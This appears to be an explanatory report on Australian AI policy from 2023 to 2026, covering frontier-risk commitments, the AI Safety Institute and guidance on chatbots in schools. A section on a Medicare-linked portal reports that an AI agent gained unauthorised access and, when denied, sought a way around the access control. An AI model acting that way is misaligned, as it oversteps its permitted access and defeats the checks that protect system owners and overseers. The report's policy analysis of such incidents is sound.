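In June 2023 the department put general chatbots in its lowest risk tier. In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian Government committed to supporting global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". These positions are consistent, because the tier was about everyday uses of a chatbot and the later phrase was about the most capable models. But the government's position did change in that it now found that its regulatory framework did not sufficiently address frontier models, and it recognised a need to consider specific obligations for those who develop, deploy or use them.

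The interim response credited the submissions, work across government and discussions at forums like the summit. It came after all of these, so the timing does not show which mattered most, but its phrase about humanity probably came from the summit. The phrase comes straight after a promise to be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which also refers to "substantial risks" from frontier AI. In London, Husic described the week of the summit, which had included an American executive order on AI, as a "seismic shift" in how the world thought about technology.

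The idea of special obligations seems to have come more from the consultation. The government reported that many submissions called for rules for frontier models before harm occurred, and that some said risk tiers would miss the unpredictable dangers of general-purpose systems. It had those submissions three months before the summit, so most likely they put frontier models on the domestic agenda and the summit made it respectable for an Australian minister to talk about catastrophic risk.

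The number of submissions is still a poor measure of public concern. Good Ancestors Policy ran workshops to help people write them, and about 50 people had attended before the original deadline. About three-quarters of them thought they were likely to make a submission, and most of those probably would not have done so without the workshops. If they all did, they wrote about a third of the roughly 100 submissions from individuals. Industry groups also organise their members, and help from a workshop does not make a submission's arguments weaker.

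### The promised safety institute

Australia quickly named Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency, CSIRO, to the panel overseeing an annual international report on frontier AI. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

Australia took longer to build a capacity to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Husic promised that Australia would create an AI safety institute. It still had none on 14 May 2025, when hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens sent an open letter to the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, on his first day. Australians for AI Safety claimed in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) that, by its own count, every other country that signed up in Seoul had delivered. The campaign was also now making a more commercial argument, that Australians would not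 use AI they did not trust and the economy would suffer. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the letter, warned that Australia risked having "little say" over the AI systems that would affect its future.

That September, 64 experts assessed five national-scale threats from AI, using a British government method for assessing national risks. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reported that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but that measures against the national-security risks of general-purpose AI were inadequate. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but it suggests that a government relying on existing law should worry most about the general-purpose models that the 2023 draft had overlooked.

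Ayres announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, 18 months after the promise in Seoul, and the National AI Plan gave it $29.9 million. Its job is to assess what new models can do, publish research, work with its counterparts abroad and advise ministers where the law needs updating. Ayres also said in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) that he wanted the institute to be able to ensure that companies complied with Australian law, but he named no powers to make them open their models for testing or delay a release.

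Fraser (2026), writing for the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, described the appointment of the institute's first general manager in July 2026 as a milestone. Little is public about what the institute has tested. In the same week, ministers issued a list of "AI safety priorities" that included a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, safety at work and surveillance pricing, all of which concerned present harms. The Consumer Policy Research Centre had used a supermarket to illustrate surveillance pricing in 2023.

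One member of the government, the assistant minister and former economist Andrew Leigh, did warn in a speech that rogue AI could wipe out humanity within a century, according to AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. But Leigh had published a book on existential risk in 2021, so his speech is weak evidence that the government had changed its mind.

### The Medicare breach

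In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a data portal on an Australian government website linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). The portal held statistics and the incident was far from catastrophic, but it was an example of the "issues of control" that Australia had acknowledged at Bletchley.

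On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies' planned duties include allowing independent evaluation of their models, keeping them secure throughout development and deployment, and notifying the government rapidly of incidents. Companies that failed to comply would face significant penalties. The plan is close to what the Gradient Institute asked for in 2023, and it would apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Australia. It still needs legislation. When Albanese first announced national AI standards in July, the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre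 laws in policy pivot*.

Two academics at Monash University welcomed the plan but found gaps in it. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, who works on the engineering of AI agents, pointed out that a reporting rule takes effect only after a breach. In his account, the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop, so when it was denied access it looked for a way around. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do, and to make agents stop and report as soon as a system denies them access. His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to hold the creators and deployers of AI systems responsible for what those systems do, which Good Ancestors Policy had also sought in 2023.

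## Banning or guiding chatbots in schools

Federal law can bind an AI company that operates in Australia, but the federal government does not run schools. States and territories run the public ones, while Catholic and independent bodies run the rest, which teach more than a third of students. A rule for every public school therefore needs the agreement of the federal education minister and all eight state and territory education ministers, and each government still usually writes its own policy. When the ministers discussed mobile phone bans in July 2023, they noted that designing and implementing the policy was up to each jurisdiction and the non-government sectors, according to the Australian Department of Education. The federal government could have attached conditions on chatbots to its school funding, but it relied on agreement instead.

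### Five states block ChatGPT

New South Wales blocked ChatGPT in its public schools in January 2023, and Queensland and Tasmania had followed by 27 January (Pearlman, 2023, *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools*). Victoria was still assessing the risks. By April, Victoria and Western Australia had also banned it, according to SSTUWA, the union for Western Australia's public school teachers. South Australia was the only state to allow the chatbot, though not for graded work.

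Most of the states with bans wanted to curb cheating and protect students from misinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *The rise of ChatGPT shows why we need a clearer approach* (2023). Tasmania's reason was that OpenAI required users to be at least 18, but this largely stopped applying in March, when OpenAI lowered the age to 13 with a parent's permission. New South Wales presented its ban as a pause while officials worked out how to use the technology safely.

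A pause was easier to defend than a permanent ban, because blocking a website on a school network does little to stop cheating at home, where students write many of their essays. Vitomir Kovanovic, an online learning expert at the University of South Australia, called the bans "symbolic" for this reason. He wanted teachers to set work that chatbots could not easily do, such as summarising a class discussion. Julie McGonigle, the head of a private school in Sydney, described a similar approach in a newspaper interview. Her students began assignments in class and handed in drafts, so a very different final version would raise suspicion.

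The bans also treated students unequally. They did not cover private schools, some of which opposed blocking ChatGPT, and public school students with a computer could still use it at home. The students most likely to miss out were those in public schools who had no good access at home. South Australia argued that students needed to learn about the technology's risks as well as its potential, which is hard to teach if students can't use it. But a school that gives students a chatbot takes on some responsibility for what the chatbot produces and for what happens to the students' data. The bans let schools avoid that responsibility until someone had decided how they should meet it.

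### From draft to framework

In February 2023 the education ministers made generative AI a national priority and agreed to develop a framework for schools. In March they agreed to set up the National AI in Schools Taskforce, with members from every jurisdiction, the non-government sectors and the national education agencies. The taskforce's consultation draft, *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, came out in July, with comments due by 16 August. Ministers approved the final version on 5 October for use from Term 1 of 2024, according to the Australian Department of Education's *The Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2023), which came out on 1 December. Some later documents date its publication to October, apparently because ministers approved the text then.

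The final National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) has six principles and 25 guiding statements. These are some of them in plainer words:

| Principle | Examples of the guiding statements |
| --- | --- |
| Teaching and learning | Schools teach students how the tools work, including their limits and biases. Assignments make clear how students may use AI. |
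| Human and social wellbeing | Using the tools does not harm anyone's wellbeing or safety. Users meet a range of ideas and perspectives. |
| Transparency | People know when a tool affects them. Vendors see that users broadly understand its methods and possible biases. |
| Fairness | People with disability and from diverse backgrounds can use the tools. Planning takes account of regional, rural and remote communities. |
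| Accountability | Teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions and answer for them. People can question a tool's results. |
| Privacy, security and safety | Tools do not collect student data unnecessarily. Students and staff take care over what they enter. |

The privacy principle also contains the framework's most definite rule, to "prohibit the sale of student data". The federal education minister, Jason Clare, took this to mean that schools should not use products that sell such data.

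The schools framework describes itself as "aspirational in nature" and is not binding by itself. A school that ignored it would face consequences only if it also broke a law or a rule of its own school system. The framework refers schools to the federal Privacy Act, which covers many private schools but generally not public ones. Public schools follow state privacy rules, which in 2023 were much weaker in some states than in others.

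### Marking essays with a chatbot

The framework does not forbid a history teacher from using a chatbot to mark a class's essays, but about half a dozen of its statements would apply.

Before a teacher uses a chatbot to mark essays, somebody has to test whether it marks reliably and whether it favours some students over others. The school has to tell students and parents what data the chatbot will collect and how the vendor will use it, and ask for consent where necessary. The teacher should remove names and private details before pasting in the essays. The school should also consider copyright, since students normally own what they write. The teacher remains accountable for the marks, and a student who thinks a mark is wrong must be able to question it.

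The framework leaves schools to decide how much of each essay a teacher must read when a program marks it. This is difficult because a close check uses up the time saved, while a glance adds little judgement. Recruiters who use hiring programs face the same problem. The framework also does not distinguish between a practice paragraph and an assessment that counts towards a final grade, though a mistake in the assessment matters far more.

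The framework covers only generative AI. An older type of essay-scoring program, which predicts a mark from features of the essay without generating text, would fall outside it, even though students have the same interest in a fair mark whichever kind of program is used.

### What changed after July

The July draft had 22 principles under six headings. The taskforce turned these into 25 guiding statements, adding separate entries for teachers' expertise and the needs of regional communities. It also moved the principle on academic integrity from fairness to teaching and learning, and improved it. In the final version, assignments should be designed to allow a fair evaluation of students, whereas the draft had oddly called for AI tools themselves to provide one.

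The final text also added a ban on selling student data and limits on collecting and keeping it. These additions made the text stricter on vendors.

In other respects the taskforce relaxed the requirements for vendors. The draft called for tools to be explainable enough for people to understand the reasoning behind an output. In the final version, vendors need only ensure that users "broadly understand" the methods and potential biases. This change was probably realistic, since even developers could not fully explain a large language model's outputs. But a vendor can now comply with a clear page of general information that does not explain why a student's essay received a C.

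The draft's explanatory notes also included an expectation that developers would build their datasets ethically and provide evidence that their products were fit for purpose. The final version has no such notes. The draft called for technical methods to protect what students typed, and its notes gave the example of stopping vendors from training models on it. The corresponding statement in the final text calls for students, teachers and staff to take "appropriate care" when they enter information, which shifts part of the responsibility from developers to users, including students.

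Only five of the 25 statements in the final framework specify who must act. The draft made schools responsible for monitoring the tools they used, whereas the final version requires the tools to be monitored "actively and regularly" without specifying by whom. A state department or national agency could do this better than a single school, but unless one volunteers, the work stays with the school.

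### The $1 million and the critics

Australia's education ministers gave $1 million to Education Services Australia, a company they own. The Australian Department of Education's media release *AI framework for schools released* said the money was to establish "product expectations" for generative AI. The department's web page said it was for updating existing privacy and security principles. These descriptions are compatible if the expectations were mainly about privacy and security. Either way, the purpose was sensible, because a school is unlikely to find out alone whether a foreign company sells its students' data, and a company is more likely to respond to one national standard than to thousands of separate inquiries.

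Progress seems to have been slow. A House of Representatives committee later urged the government to speed up both this work and an implementation plan for the framework, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The committee also wanted funding for hubs where schools could get technical advice. Schools had therefore started using the framework before there was a national plan for implementing it.

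Researchers had made a similar complaint within days of the release, in *Australia has its first framework for AI use in schools*. They wrote that the framework put "an extraordinary onus on schools and teachers", who might lack the qualifications and time to assess algorithms and apply copyright law. They also thought that it understated the bias in generative AI, and that little research showed that the technology helped students learn. They wanted the next version to specify which low-stakes tasks suited a chatbot, leave high-stakes marking to humans, and require teachers to disclose when they used AI to plan lessons.

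The objection that even developers struggle to explain their models is weaker against the final text than it would have been against the draft. The objection about workload is stronger. Ministers expected AI to reduce teachers' administrative work, and it may eventually, but the testing, consultation and redesign of assignments come first.

In *Gaps remain in the AI framework for schools*, the Independent Education Union, which represents teachers in non-government schools, welcomed the recognition of teachers' expertise. In *New AI framework for schools can be further improved*, the union said it wanted the first review to deal with workload, consultation and the "commercial encroachment" of AI.

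Several ministers stressed that AI would not replace teachers. Western Australia had blocked ChatGPT earlier that year, but its minister, Tony Buti, expected AI to change marking and assessment. The New South Wales minister, Prue Car, worried that AI could entrench inequities among students, which had been one of the arguments against the bans.

### Chatbots run by the states

South Australia had meanwhile avoided much of the dispute by working with Microsoft on a chatbot for schools, EdChat, with extra protection for students' data. It began a trial in eight secondary schools in 2023. New South Wales started testing its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, in 16 public schools in early 2024. NSWEduChat is limited to school subjects and is meant to lead students towards an answer with questions instead of writing essays for them. In late 2025 the state opened it to all public school students from Year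 5, less than three years after blocking ChatGPT.

A state-run chatbot deals well with the privacy problem and gives students without a paid account at home access to one. It does less to prevent cheating, because students can still get a finished essay from an ordinary chatbot after school.

The numbers of schools show how quickly the states expanded access, but they don't measure whether students learnt more. National work on that question had barely begun. The taskforce's plan for 2024–25 included "scoping potential research" into how generative AI affects learning, particularly among disadvantaged students. Officials were therefore still deciding what to study after schools had started using the technology.

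### The reviews

Ministers had promised to review the framework within 12 months of publication and every year after that. They endorsed the first review in June 2025, 18 months after the framework's release in December 2023. The taskforce said in the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* that it was "satisfied" with the framework, and it announced no changes to the text.

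The taskforce was judging its own work, and the short review it published contains no figures on how schools used AI or what happened to their students. The review's main example of the framework's foresight is that it predicted the rise of deepfakes. This is generous, because the framework does not use the word "deepfakes", although its general statements on wellbeing and safety would cover a student who made a fake nude image of a classmate.

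The review did report that the national curriculum authority had published material showing teachers where AI fits into existing subjects, and that Education Services Australia was still working on the product expectations. The taskforce also listed workload and "market power" among six areas for national work, which partly addressed the union's concerns. None of this required a new framework. The researchers' request for a clear line on high-stakes marking did require one, but the review did not address it.

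The taskforce promised another review for 2025. In August 2026, the Australian Department of Education's official page for the framework, *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools*, still offered only the 2023 text and the 2024 review. So schools were working from guidance written for the chatbots of 2023, although by 2026 a student could have an AI agent do a whole assignment.

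In July 2026 ministers agreed to discuss the use and impact of AI in schools at their next meeting, due in October, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Communiqué* (2026). In September the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published results from its 2025 tests of 15-year-olds. Australia's scores in mathematics and reading were its lowest on record, and Clare called for a "good digital detox" in schools, as Information Age reported. Half of Australian students said they used AI to help them learn at least once a week.

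In the same tests, students who used chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts had lower science scores on average. The chatbots may not have caused the lower scores, since students who struggle with a text have more reason to ask for a summary. Australia's results in mathematics and reading had also been falling since long before ChatGPT. Clare did not propose to bring back the bans. He told the ABC that students needed to learn about AI, including "how to use it and how not to use it", which was close to South Australia's position in early 2023.
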